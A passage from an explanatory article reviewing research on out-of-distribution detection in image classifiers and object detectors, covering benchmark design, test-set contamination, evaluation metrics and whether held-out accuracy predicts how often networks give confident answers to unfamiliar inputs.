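To test this, they tried to make a fully trained network forget the atypical pictures. They switched off a random part of its parameters, which mostly caused errors on atypical pictures, and recorded the loss $\hat{\ell}$ of the damaged network. They then continued training the original network to bring its loss $\ell$ close to $\hat{\ell}$ instead of zero, by minimising $|\ell - \hat{\ell}|$ plus a constant. Whenever the loss fell below the target, training pushed it back up. This lowered the average FPR95 on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100,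 which is consistent with the explanation. The result is not conclusive, because raising the loss changes more about a network than which pictures it has memorised.

Zhu and colleagues also report that in every setting they tried, with different network designs and training schedules, some earlier stage of training had a better FPR95 than the last one. That is weak evidence on its own, because the best of many measurements is always at least as good as the final one, and random variation will usually make it a little better. The steady decline in performance after epoch 60, on several OOD datasets and over repeated runs, is more convincing.

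The last stretch of training, as accuracy on the training set approached 100%, made this network more likely to hallucinate at fixed coverage. An engineer can't simply stop at the best epoch, because finding it requires OOD images, and the best epoch may differ between collections of them. Stopping early also loses some held-out accuracy. The result comes from one network at different points in training, and comparisons between separately trained networks can give different results.

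### Radar images that are unfamiliar but have a right label

A detector can do harm by rejecting shifted inputs that the classifier would have labeled correctly. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, measured this with radar images of ten kinds of military vehicle. Real radar images are expensive to collect, so they trained their networks on 806 simulated ones, adding heavy random noise during training. They tested the networks on real images of the same vehicles.

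Their detector measured the distance from an input's feature vector to the nearest feature vector in a reference set of noisy simulated images. They set the limit so that 1% of the reference images would exceed it. The table gives the range over the four networks, A to D, that they examined closely.

| Test images | Labeled correctly | Rejected as outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise as in training | 93.7–96.1% | 1.3–1.6% |
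| Simulated, without noise | 91.0–99.1% | 48.3–92.0% |
| Measured, from similar angles | 69.0–87.2% | 15.8–32.1% |
| Measured, from a steeper angle | 26.3–80.7% | 81.6–95.6% |
| Photographs of small objects | No right label | 100% |
| Random noise | No right label | 100% |

Among the images from similar angles, the detector rated the simulated images without noise as the most unusual, yet the networks labeled them most accurately. This is probably because the networks were trained only on noisy versions. Removing the noise made the vehicles easier to recognize but also moved the images away from the reference set.

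Rejecting outliers helped on the measured images but also had a drawback. The counts below are calculated from the accuracies Rainey and colleagues report for accepted and rejected images.

| 1,345 measured images | Network A | Network D |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers if the network never abstains | 417 | 172 |
| Wrong answers after rejecting outliers | 223 | 76 |
| Correct answers lost by rejecting outliers | 212 | 336 |

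The hallucination rate fell from 31.0% to 16.6% for A and from 12.8% to 5.7% for D. For D, the detector withheld about three and a half correct answers for every wrong one it prevented. That would be worthwhile if a misreading were ten times as bad as a rejection. But on the simulated images without noise, A's detector withheld 875 correct answers to prevent 16 wrong ones.

Rainey and colleagues conclude that their detector is not a good substitute for measuring accuracy. The steep-angle images support this, since D had both the highest share of outliers and the highest accuracy, though there were only 114 of these images, showing two of the ten vehicles. The accuracy on measured images from similar angles is somewhat inflated, because Rainey and colleagues chose the amount of training noise by testing on some of those images. Without noise, accuracy on that subset was only 11% to 26%.

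The last two rows are a large improvement on Goodfellow's digit network. None of the four networks' detectors accepted any of 7,200 noise images, which puts the hallucination rate on that kind of noise below about 0.04% at the 95% confidence level. The networks had trained with noise, and the detectors used feature distance instead of the network's confidence, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two caused the improvement. The 7,200 photographs show only 100 different objects, so they support a much looser limit.

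### Known labels, unknown frequency

The radar study shows why it can be hard to decide which inputs a detector should reject. Tyree, Rupp and colleagues (2025) argue in *phepy* that real datasets often leave unclear which inputs are in-distribution, and they built three artificial datasets where the answer is known by construction. In one, the training points lie along a line. In another, they lie around a wavy circle, with none inside. In the third, the points have ten coordinates, one of which is the same for every training point, so any input with a different value there is OOD.

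The Mahalanobis distance, computed directly on the inputs, had an AUROC of 0.999 on the line, 0.637 on the circle and 0.455 on the ten-coordinate data. It fails on the circle because the average of the training points is at the empty centre, so the detector rates inputs there as the most in-distribution. A Gaussian process, which can represent more complicated shapes, scored 0.878, 0.998 and 0.967. Neither detector was better on all three datasets, even though every input was known to be either in-distribution or OOD. This was known only because Tyree and colleagues chose a boundary, counting points within two standard deviations of the line or the outline as in-distribution.

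A researcher who makes the inputs also chooses how many are noise, and this affects the share of the classifier's answers that are hallucinated. If the digit network that answered 98.35% of noise images also answers 99% of real digits, about 9.9% of its answers are hallucinated when one input in ten is noise, and about 0.1% when one in a thousand is. Goodfellow's experiment doesn't show which figure applies to a bank's scanner, because that depends on how much of the scanner's input is noise.

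## Benchmarks built from real images

Researchers compare detection methods on shared benchmarks made from existing collections of photographs. *OpenOOD* (2022) describes the usual design. One dataset serves as in-distribution, and several others that share no classes with it serve as out-of-distribution. Some of these are near (only the classes are new) and others are far (the style differs too). Researchers then run a classifier on all the datasets and report FPR95 and AUROC for each out-of-distribution one.

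The ImageNet version uses 50,000 validation photographs from ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the in-distribution test. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) lists its five OOD datasets. SSB-hard and NINCO are near, while iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O are far. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) puts more weight on near datasets than earlier benchmarks did, because most of the OOD data in older papers would count as far.

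This method takes little work because nobody has to label the OOD images one by one. Every image in an added dataset counts as unknown, so any answer the classifier gives to it counts as wrong.

### Current scores on ImageNet

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detection scores on EVA02-L, a network that correctly labels 91.5% of ImageNet's validation photographs. The table gives the best of the 21 results for each dataset.

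| OOD dataset | Group | Images | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | Near | 49,000 | 33.1% | 92.7% |
| NINCO | Near | 5,879 | 16.9% | 96.7% |
| iNaturalist (plants) | Far | 10,000 | 1.2% | 99.8% |
| OpenImage-O | Far | 17,632 | 5.8% | 98.8% |
| Textures | Far | 5,640 | 21.2% | 94.1% |

The near datasets average an FPR95 of 25.0% and an AUROC of 94.7%, while the far datasets average 9.4% and 97.6%. However, the network does worse on Textures, a far dataset, than on NINCO, a near one.

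An FPR95 of 33.1% means that, at a threshold where the classifier answers 950 of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, it also gives hallucinated answers to 331 of 1,000 photographs like those in SSB-hard. If 100 of 1,000 inputs were like SSB-hard and the rest were ImageNet photographs, it would give about 33 hallucinated answers and 855 others, or roughly one hallucinated answer in 27.

These figures are optimistic because each comes from the score that did best on that dataset, whereas an engineer has to choose one score before seeing the results. A score called ViM did best on SSB-hard and iNaturalist. Mahalanobis++, which scales every feature vector to length one before computing the Mahalanobis distance, did best on the other three datasets.

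The results also depend heavily on the network. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) reports results for ConvNeXt-B, a smaller network, on the same five datasets. GEN is another score computed from the softmax probabilities, and PLUS is a signal that the paper proposes adding to existing scores.

| Score on ConvNeXt-B | Near FPR95 | Near AUROC | Far FPR95 | Far AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 74.1% | 78.3% | 71.5% | 82.3% |
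| Energy | 91.1% | 64.8% | 95.6% | 52.6% |
| GEN | 59.0% | 83.0% | 47.4% | 90.0% |
| GEN with PLUS | 52.6% | 85.0% | 37.2% | 91.9% |

With plain softmax confidence, this network would answer about three quarters of the near images. The energy score is close to chance on the far datasets, but it does better in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), where its FPR95 on the same three far datasets averages 38.4%, against 51.4% for softmax. In that paper, though, softmax does slightly better on SSB-hard (74.5% against 76.5%).

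### When "unknown" images contain known objects

He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models*, found that some answers counted as hallucinations in such tests were correct. They studied YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors, which find the objects in a picture, draw a box around each one and label it from a fixed list. For self-driving cars, the concern is that a detector will mistake an unfamiliar object for a pedestrian and make the car brake.

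He and colleagues add a filter that gives each box a score, which is high when the object looks unfamiliar. If the score reaches a threshold $\tau$, the filter replaces the label with "OOD". They define the hallucination errors in an image $I$ as

$$\text{err}(I) = \big|\{(b_i, y_i) \in f(I) : g(b_i, I) < \tau\}\big|$$

where $f(I)$ is the set of boxes $b_i$ and labels $y_i$ that the detector produces and $g$ is the filter's score. In words, it is the number of boxes that keep their labels in an image that contains no known objects. Unlike $H(\tau)$, this is a count and not a rate. One picture can produce several errors, and a detector can also avoid an error by drawing no box at all.

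The definition works only if the image contains no known objects. The standard test set for this task contains 1,852 pictures from OpenImages, each labelled "unknown" as a whole, with no labels for individual objects. He et al. searched these pictures with a second detector that recognises over 500 categories and found 220 known objects in 104 of them. These objects make better detectors get worse results. For example, if a supposedly unknown street scene contains three cars and the detector being tested labels all three correctly, the test records three hallucinations.

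The test used two detectors. One was trained to detect the classes in PASCAL-VOC, a set of everyday photographs, and the other those in BDD-100K, a set of driving scenes.

| Detector trained on | Known objects, as a share of all detections in "unknown" pictures | Rise in FPR95 caused by the affected pictures |
|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-VOC | 12.75% | 9.85 points |
| BDD-100K | 13.77% | 5.58 points |

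Only 5.6% of the pictures were affected, but each had about two known objects on average, and detectors are good at finding those.

Let $c$ be the share of boxes that show known objects, $a$ the share of those boxes that the filter accepts, and $H$ the true rate on the remaining boxes. The measured rate is then $(1-c)H + ca$, which is too high by $c(a-H)$. For example, if $c$ is 13%, $a$ is 95% and $H$ is 40%, the measured rate is 47%.

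By the same formula, known objects making up 12.75% of boxes could add 9.85 points only if the true rate was below about 23%, but the lowest FPR95 that He and colleagues report for any filter on this pair of datasets is about 45%. They measured the rise by removing whole pictures, including any other boxes in them, so some of the 9.85 points probably comes from those boxes. The driving-scene figure fits the formula without this explanation.

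The in-distribution pictures have the opposite problem, because some contain unknown objects that nobody labeled. He and colleagues estimate that these make up about 4% of the objects in the BDD-100K test pictures and 6% in PASCAL-VOC. Testers usually set the threshold so that the filter rejects at most 5% of the boxes in these pictures. If the detector labels a camel "horse" and the filter correctly rejects the box, that rejection counts toward the 5%. The tester would then have to loosen the threshold to compensate, which lets more unknown objects through in the other half of the test. He and colleagues did not measure how much the unlabeled objects change FPR95.

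He and colleagues also point to known objects that look unusual, such as birds with rare shapes or colours. Removing these from the PASCAL-VOC pictures lowered the FPR95 of their nearest-neighbour filter from 53.8% to 44.7%. This is a different kind of correction, because a user would still want the detector to find an odd-looking bird. They recommend reporting results both with and without such objects.

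### Training an object detector to ignore unfamiliar objects

He and colleagues then tried to prevent the hallucinations. They asked a language model to suggest categories that resemble the known ones, checked the suggestions by hand, and collected about 2,000 pictures. They trained the detectors for another 20 epochs on the original data plus these pictures, treating everything in the new pictures as background so that drawing a box there raised the loss.

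To test the result, they built two cleaner sets of about 1,000 pictures each, one near the training distribution and one far from it, and checked them by hand for known objects. The table gives the number of hallucinated boxes.

| Detector and test set | Original | With filter | Retrained | Retrained, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD-100K, near | 708 | 297 | 145 | 78 |
| BDD-100K, far | 641 | 290 | 136 | 83 |
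| PASCAL-VOC, near | 991 | 424 | 364 | 195 |
| PASCAL-VOC, far | 431 | 176 | 140 | 87 |

Retraining and the filter together reduced the total for the driving detector from 1,349 to 161, the 88% reduction that He and colleagues claim. Retraining alone removed 79% and the filter alone 56%. For PASCAL-VOC, the two together removed about 80%.

Retraining lowered mean average precision, a standard measure of how well a detector finds and labels known objects, by about one percentage point. The filter also rejects some correct boxes. The counts in the last column are for thresholds that He and colleagues set after removing the unusual known objects, so in practice the filter would reject more than 5% of all known objects. With those objects left in, the filter's FPR95 on the retrained driving detector implies a reduction in hallucinations of about 87%, with about 180 remaining instead of 161.

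A detector that hallucinates less may not make a car safer if it does so by missing objects. In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) worry about obstacles that the detector never boxes, because the rest of the system then has nothing to react to. In one of their tests, a detector trained only on known classes boxed 142 of 557 road obstacles. They inserted artificial objects into street scenes and trained the detector to label them as a separate "OOD" class. It then found 474 of the obstacles, but false boxes also rose from 144 to 471, and precision on known objects fell from 42.2% to 40.6%.

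Ilyas and colleagues do not report FPR95 or AUROC, because both require separate sets of known and unknown images. A single street photo can contain a known object, such as a car, alongside an unknown one, such as a lost mattress.

### Cleaner test sets for image classifiers

Classifier benchmarks are also contaminated with images of known classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues report that Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein found such photographs in 2023 when they inspected samples from the existing ImageNet benchmarks. Bitterwolf's team therefore built NINCO and checked every image in it. In 2024, Yang and colleagues did the same for ImageNet-OOD, a larger set of 31,802 photographs.

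For EVA02-L, using the best-performing score on each dataset, the FPR95 is 16.9% on NINCO and 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD. Rozumnyi and colleagues also pooled the cleaned samples from eleven older datasets, 2,715 images in all, and got 12.2%, compared with an average of 22.6% over the full datasets. Contamination may not explain the whole difference, because the pooled sample has a different mix of images. But the drop is large, even though the pooled result uses a single score for all eleven sources.

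ImageNet has the opposite kind of mistake. An earlier project rechecked all 50,000 validation photographs and assigned none of the 1,000 labels to 2,597 of them. Rozumnyi and colleagues had two annotators examine each of these, and a third helped settle disagreements.

| Verdict | Photographs |
|---|---|
| Shows an identifiable object from outside the 1,000 classes | 655 |
| Contains a known class after all | 962 |
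| Impossible to decide | 980 |

One of the 655 photographs shows a small fish called a Denison barb, which ImageNet labels "electric ray". As a test set, these photographs are far harder than any of the others. EVA02-L has an FPR95 of 65.0% on them (with a margin of error of about 4 points), nearly four times its rate on NINCO. They matter much less as a flaw in the in-distribution data, because at that rate EVA02-L rejects about 230 of them, or 0.5% of the validation set, so leaving them in would hardly change the threshold.

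Rozumnyi and colleagues suggest that NINCO and ImageNet-OOD may be easier because their photographs come from elsewhere. A detector could flag those photographs by their style, even if it can't detect new classes. The 655 photographs went through the same collection process as the rest of ImageNet, so they don't offer that cue. However, they are in ImageNet only because human labelers mistook them for known classes, so they are unusually confusing. ImageNet's training set may contain similar mistakes, in which case the network learned from some barbs labeled as rays. The 65% is therefore a rate for the hardest cases and probably too high for an ordinary photograph of a new class.

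### Tuning on the outliers used for testing

He and colleagues counted the hallucinations on their two new test sets during retraining and chose a version of the detector that balanced these counts against its accuracy on known objects. If the counts influenced the choice, that version may do better on those pictures than on others.

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?*, proposed using three datasets to avoid tuning and testing a detector on the same outlier dataset. The engineer trains on a source dataset, tunes the detector to separate that data from a validation set of outliers, and measures accuracy on a third dataset not used in either step. For example, with digits as the source, the engineer could choose the threshold using pictures of clothing and test it on pictures of letters. Shafaei and colleagues repeat this for every compatible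 combination of datasets and average the results. They use equal numbers of known and unknown inputs, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

A network trained to tell the source dataset from the validation outliers shows why the third dataset matters. It was nearly perfect on new images from the first two datasets, but its accuracy fell to 68% on the third. ODIN, the best established method, adjusts the logits and slightly alters the input before computing the softmax probability. Its accuracy averaged below 80% on the more realistic images.

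*OpenOOD v1.5* follows part of this rule by keeping its OOD training, validation and test data strictly separate. Lee and Kang measured the effect of not doing so. They fitted detectors of increasing complexity on half of an OOD dataset and tested them on the other half, which is a common check. They then refitted the detectors on the benchmark's other OOD datasets instead and tested them on the same images. The table gives average AUROCs over 11 ImageNet networks and six network designs trained on CIFAR-100. For the second row, they chose the constant using the benchmark's designated validation data.

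| What the researchers fitted using OOD images | ImageNet, same dataset | ImageNet, unseen dataset | CIFAR-100, same dataset | CIFAR-100, unseen dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1% | 89.1% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| One constant | 89.4% | 89.4% | 80.7% | 80.7% |
| 13 weights | 92.1% | 90.2% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| A linear classifier on the features | 98.9% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 74.7% |

Most of the gain behind the 98.9% AUROC disappears on an unseen dataset. On CIFAR-100, the linear classifier performs worse than a score that uses no OOD images. Choosing a single constant on the validation data does not hurt performance.

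Lee and Kang explain the loss geometrically. Let $\Delta_t$ be the vector from the average in-distribution feature to the average feature of OOD dataset $t$, with lengths measured in standard deviations. A linear detector fitted on dataset $t$ points along $\Delta_t$ and separates the two averages by its full length. A detector fitted on other datasets points in their average direction, at an angle $\theta_t$ to $\Delta_t$, and separates them only by $\lVert\Delta_t\rVert\cos\theta_t$. The loss is therefore

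$$\lVert \Delta_t \rVert\,(1 - \cos\theta_t)$$

The fitted detector has mostly learned what one particular dataset looks like. With a length of 3 and an angle of 60 degrees, the separation falls from 3 to 1.5, which lowers the AUROC from about 98% to 86% if the scores are normally distributed.

Rozumnyi and colleagues' experiments with image-and-text models show how much it helps to know the outliers in advance. Such a model can label a photograph by comparing it with the names of the 1,000 classes. If other names are added, the model can reject a photograph that matches one of them better. On the 655 photographs, SigLIP2-g had an FPR95 of 51.3% when a language model suggested the extra names, and 6.0% when they were the true names of the objects shown. Rozumnyi and colleagues present the 6.0% only as a bound, since nobody would have the true names in practice.

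A large network's training data can also include the outliers used to test it. The photographs in ImageNet-OOD come from the larger ImageNet-21k collection, and EVA02-L was trained on ImageNet-21k before its final training on the 1,000 classes. That earlier training may have included some of the "unknown" objects with their correct labels, so the network's 18.8% on this set may be too favourable an estimate for classes that are new to it.

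### Unfamiliar inputs and ordinary mistakes in one test

FPR95 does not measure whether the in-distribution answers are right, so a benchmark can penalise a useful abstention. If a classifier withholds the label "dog" from an in-distribution photo of a cat, the user avoids a mistake, but the benchmark counts the photo as wrongly rejected. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, object that most papers on OOD detection state the goal of catching a classifier's errors and then test something else.

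They propose to score everything with the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC. The tester sorts the $n$ inputs from most to least confident and computes

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\text{wrong answers among the } k \text{ most confident}}{k}$$

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the error rate among the answers given, averaged over every possible confidence threshold. If a classifier gets one of four inputs wrong and is least confident in that answer, its error rates when it answers one, two, three and all four inputs are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, and the AURC is 6.3%. If the wrong answer has the second-lowest confidence, the rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, and the AURC is 14.6%. A more accurate classifier also gets a lower AURC, so a method can't improve its result by making the classifier produce more mistakes that are easy to catch.

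Jaeger and colleagues compared softmax confidence with methods from several research fields on six image datasets. Their tests included ordinary new photographs, shifted inputs and new classes. The table compares two scores on a vision transformer, a common network design, trained on CIFAR-100.

| Test inputs | AURC, softmax | AURC, Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| New in-distribution photographs | 1.4% | 2.1% |
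| Unfamiliar members of known groups | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Photographs with blur, noise and similar damage | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| With new classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| With new classes from TinyImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| With house numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

No published method in the study beat the softmax scores over the full range of tests. Softmax was best or close to best on ordinary and shifted inputs, but methods designed for OOD detection often did better on new classes, as in two of the last three rows. The percentages in those rows depend on how many new-class inputs the tester includes, so an AURC, like the hallucinated share of answers $F$, is specific to one mixture of inputs.

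They also found that a rounding error had been making softmax look worse than it is. Computers usually store probabilities as 32-bit numbers, which round values extremely close to 1 to exactly 1. With two labels, this happens once the logits differ by about 17. Two images with differences of 20 and 30 both get a confidence of exactly 1, so no threshold can separate them. On CIFAR-10, the vision transformer's AURC was 0.35% with 32-bit numbers and 0.10% with 64-bit ones. Earlier papers that compared a new method with 32-bit softmax on such a network may have overstated the method's improvement.

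Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, followed Jaeger and colleagues' protocol with 22 scores on four datasets. Scores based on the probabilities, including softmax and GEN, were again the best at detecting mistakes on in-distribution inputs, but the earlier finding did not hold for OOD inputs.

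The best score for detecting OOD inputs depended on the network and on how much the inputs differed from the training data. For convolutional networks, the energy score and the largest logit did best on datasets similar to the training data, and scores based on distances or directions among the features became more competitive as similarity fell. For vision transformers, most of the best scores measured how badly a simplified model of the training features reproduces the features of a new input. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict which scores would work well for a network from the geometry of its training features, without OOD images. This worked between two convolutional designs, but on ImageNet networks the predicted shortlist was no better than a random one of the same size.

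Their OOD datasets contain new classes, so the study doesn't retest the claim that softmax is also best on shifted inputs. It cites a 2023 study of medical images in which no score beat softmax across all sources of error, but Jaeger was an author of that study too, so it isn't independent support for the claim.

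## Comparisons of many trained classifiers: does accuracy predict hallucination?

Developers who publish a classifier usually report its accuracy but often don't report how it responds to OOD inputs. If more accurate classifiers also hallucinated less, readers could use a classifier's accuracy to roughly estimate how much it hallucinates. Several research groups have tested dozens or hundreds of trained networks to look for such a relationship.

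The comparisons all used held-out accuracy. Training accuracy provably sets no limit on the hallucination rate, and it also varies too little to be useful, because many modern networks label nearly all of their training examples correctly. On a training set of 50,000 pictures, a network with 99.9% training accuracy and one with 100% differ on only 50 pictures, which is too few to rank them by. Held-out accuracy varies far more. On ImageNet, it was 57.4% for AlexNet and 76.2% for the later ResNet-50, so it could at least in principle separate good networks from bad ones.

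### The evidence that accuracy helps

*Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) reported a Pearson correlation of 0.95 between held-out accuracy and AUROC, where 1 means that the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 means no linear relationship. The experiments used one small network design and three training methods, and withheld some classes of small image collections from training. For example, networks were trained on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 and tested on the other four, or trained on 20 of the 200 classes in TinyImageNet and tested on the other 180. The opposite result was also plausible, because a network that fits its known classes very closely might develop features that suit only those classes, and then do badly on new ones.

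That figure is less impressive than it looks because it pools all the collections. Handwritten digits are easy to classify and new digits are fairly easy to detect, while TinyImageNet is hard in both respects. These differences could produce a high correlation even if, within each collection, the more accurate networks were no better at detection.

Their ImageNet experiment avoids this problem, since every network has the same 1,000 known classes. They tested several families of network on an easy set and a hard set of 1,000 unknown classes each, chosen by how far the classes are from the known ones in ImageNet's tree of categories. The correlation was 0.63 on the easy set and 0.88 on the hard one. Among the ResNets alone it was 1.00 and 0.99. One vision transformer departed from the trend, but it had already trained on some of the "unknown" classes.

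Vaze and colleagues also tried to improve detection by improving accuracy. They trained the small network for longer, varied its training pictures more, and used label smoothing, which replaces the target probability of 1 for the correct label with something slightly lower. On TinyImageNet, the AUROC of plain softmax confidence rose to 82.7%, from 57.7% in an earlier paper. When they applied the same improvements to a more elaborate open-set method, its average AUROC was within 0.03 points of the AUROC they got by using the network's largest logit as the score. Some of the progress credited to new detection methods may therefore have come from better training.

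They explain the correlation with calibration. A classifier is calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when its confidence is 0.7, and likewise for every other confidence. Minimising cross-entropy with unlimited data produces a calibrated classifier, so they argue that networks with fewer errors on new inputs should be closer to calibrated, and that a network whose confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong should have low confidence on new classes. The last step doesn't follow, because calibration describes confidence on in-distribution inputs. A network could be perfectly calibrated on cats and dogs while giving every airplane a confidence of 0.99.

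### A test of 525 classifiers

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, ran a much larger comparison, with 525 ImageNet classifiers from two public libraries. They took the unknown classes from the larger ImageNet-21k collection. They left out broader and narrower versions of the known classes, such as "bear" where "brown bear" is known, and objects that often appear in the same picture as a known one, such as pool tables and pool balls.

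They then sorted the unknown classes by difficulty, separately for each network. They measured the difficulty of a class by the network's average softmax confidence on 150 photographs of it. The 1,000 classes with the lowest confidence made up level 0, and the 1,000 with the highest made up level 10. They used another 50 photographs per class for the test.

Two networks at level 5 are therefore tested on different pictures, though both sets come from the middle of the same pool. Testing every network on the same pictures also has a problem. The older test set ImageNet-O contains pictures chosen because a ResNet-50 had trouble with them, and every other network in the study did better on it than ResNet-50.

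The Spearman rank correlation between the networks' accuracy and their average AUROC was 0.65, and it was between 0.6 and 0.73 at each of levels 0 to 8. At level 10, detection was close to chance for every network, including the most accurate. Some of the classes at this level would fool most people too. Every network labeled more than half of the viceroy butterflies as monarchs, and the visible difference between the two species is a black line across the hindwing.

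Among the most accurate fifth of the networks, the correlation fell to between 0.34 and 0.43. The relationship between accuracy and AUROC may still be the same at all levels of accuracy, because these networks differ so little in accuracy that a drop of this size is expected. If accuracy and AUROC follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.65, the correlation within the top fifth by accuracy is about 0.37. Even so, accuracy is less useful to an engineer who is choosing among good networks.

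For such an engineer, a more informative measure was how well a network's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones on in-distribution inputs, which Galil and colleagues also calculated. Across all the networks, this measure correlated with OOD detection less strongly than accuracy did (0.4 to 0.5), but among the most accurate fifth it correlated more strongly (0.54 to 0.77).

To see what these correlations are worth, take two networks at random and bet that the more accurate one has the higher AUROC. If the two measures are jointly normal with a Pearson correlation of $r$, the bet wins with probability

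$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

and a Spearman correlation needs only a small adjustment first.

| Networks compared | Correlation | Chance that the more accurate one has the higher AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Vaze and colleagues, ImageNet, hard unknown classes | 0.88 | 84% |
| Vaze and colleagues, ImageNet, easy unknown classes | 0.63 | 72% |
| Galil and colleagues, all 525 | 0.65 | 73% |
| Galil and colleagues, most accurate fifth | 0.34–0.43 | 62–65% |

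Guessing which of two networks is better at detecting new classes would be right 50% of the time. On this evidence, accuracy helps predict which one is better, but not reliably.

### Fifty-six versions of one network

Krumpl and colleagues objected that the earlier studies changed too many things at once. A large transformer and a small convolutional network differ in design, size and training as well as in accuracy. They therefore tested only one design, ResNet-50, and one training set, ImageNet, and varied the training recipe. Besides the original recipe, their 56 networks came from four main groups:

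- adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network
- data augmentation, which distorts or blends the training pictures
- contrastive and self-supervised training, most of which brings in the labels only at the end
- longer and more elaborate versions of ordinary training

They tested 21 detection scores on eight OOD datasets. Five were the usual near-OOD and far-OOD datasets for ImageNet. The other three were handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, and artificial images that imitate problems such as a faulty sensor.

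More accurate networks tended to have a higher AUROC up to a held-out accuracy of 76.19%, which is the accuracy of the original recipe. Above that accuracy, the AUROC declined slightly.

| Networks | Spearman correlation between accuracy and AUROC |
|---|---|
| Up to the original recipe's accuracy | 0.38 |
| At or above it | −0.08 |
| All 56 | 0.04 |

The same rise and fall appeared on near, far, extreme and artificial inputs. The overall correlation was equally negligible with FPR95 in place of AUROC, at −0.04. The negative sign is expected because a lower FPR95 is better.

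Most of the networks in the rising part came from adversarial training, which lowers accuracy and also brings the logits closer together. The correlation of 0.38 may therefore largely reflect the effect of adversarial training on both accuracy and AUROC. It doesn't show that raising a weak network's accuracy by some other means would improve its AUROC.

The fall is small, and its statistical support is weaker than it appears. Krumpl and colleagues report that even the correlation of 0.04 is highly significant. With 56 networks, a correlation that small could easily be chance, so the calculation must have used the thousands of individual results, up to 9,408 if each combination of network, score and dataset counts once. These results aren't independent, because each network appears in 168 of them. It is safer to conclude only that gains in accuracy beyond the original recipe's brought no general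 improvement in detection.

### How a better recipe can increase the overlap

Krumpl and colleagues attribute the fall to training recipes that discourage extreme outputs. One is MixUp, which blends two training pictures and their labels in the same proportion. For a picture that is 70% dog and 30% cat, cross-entropy is lowest when the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.7 and "cat" 0.3, which requires their logits to differ by $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. For an unblended picture of a dog, cross-entropy keeps falling as the difference grows. Training on blends is therefore less likely to produce very large logits.

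Krumpl and colleagues found that when classifiers were trained with MixUp, with a related method called CutMix that pastes part of one picture into another, or with a newer recipe from the software library TorchVision, their features took up less of the available space and their largest logits fell in a narrower range, so known and unknown inputs overlapped more. These changes need not reduce accuracy, because the label depends only on which logit is largest. But many detection scores rely on ordinary photographs having larger logits, or stronger features, than unfamiliar ones.

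Shrinking every logit by the same factor would not change how inputs rank by their largest logit, so it would not change the AUROC. The explanation therefore works only if in-distribution inputs lose more of their advantage over out-of-distribution inputs than the overall shrinking accounts for. The explanation fits the measured features and logits, but a training recipe changes many things about a network, and the compression may not be the only change that matters.

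The effect also depends on the detection score. The fall was pronounced for ReAct, which clips unusually strong features, and for SCALE, which rescales them. It was negligible for GEN and for GRAM, which uses statistics of the features from many layers, and KLM showed no fall. SCALE still had the best average rank over the 56 networks, but it performed at or near its best on the original recipe. Krumpl and colleagues suspect that researchers had fitted such scores to the networks they tested them on.

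The pairing of recipe and score accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either did alone. Excluding the near datasets, on which all the scores perform poorly, raised the figure to 33%. An engineer who replaces a network with a more accurate version of the same design may therefore need a different detector.

### Part of the correlation is arithmetic

When softmax confidence is the score, a more accurate network gets a better AUROC even if its response to OOD inputs stays the same. This is because the overall AUROC is a weighted average of two others, one comparing correctly classified held-out inputs with OOD inputs and one comparing misclassified held-out inputs with OOD inputs, and held-out accuracy sets the weights. Krumpl and colleagues measured both AUROCs for three scores.

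| Score | AUROC, correctly labeled inputs against OOD | AUROC, mislabeled inputs against OOD | Gain in overall AUROC from 10 points of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 90.7% | 67.7% | 2.3 points |
| Distance to nearest training features | 89.1% | 84.0% | 0.5 points |
| GRAM | 89.7% | 89.7% | 0 points |

The last column assumes that the other two stay fixed while accuracy rises by ten percentage points. Studies that use softmax confidence, as Galil and colleagues did, would find some positive correlation for this reason alone. The higher accuracy helps the user in one way, since fewer inputs get the low scores typical of mislabeled inputs, but it doesn't mean that the network has become less confident about airplanes.

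Arithmetic doesn't fully explain the rise and fall, though. Averaged over all 21 scores, the pattern appeared for both correctly labeled and mislabeled inputs, and the two AUROCs had a correlation of 0.87.

### Why the studies disagree

Studies disagree partly because they covered networks with different ranges of accuracy. Krumpl and colleagues find a positive correlation among networks of low to moderate accuracy, and they suggest that earlier studies which found one mostly covered such networks. In a 2024 paper, Wang, Vaze and Han, two of whom had worked on the original open-set study, found a negative correlation in large-scale tests. Krumpl and colleagues say that this paper examined a narrow group of networks in the context of outlier exposure and so missed the rise at lower accuracies.

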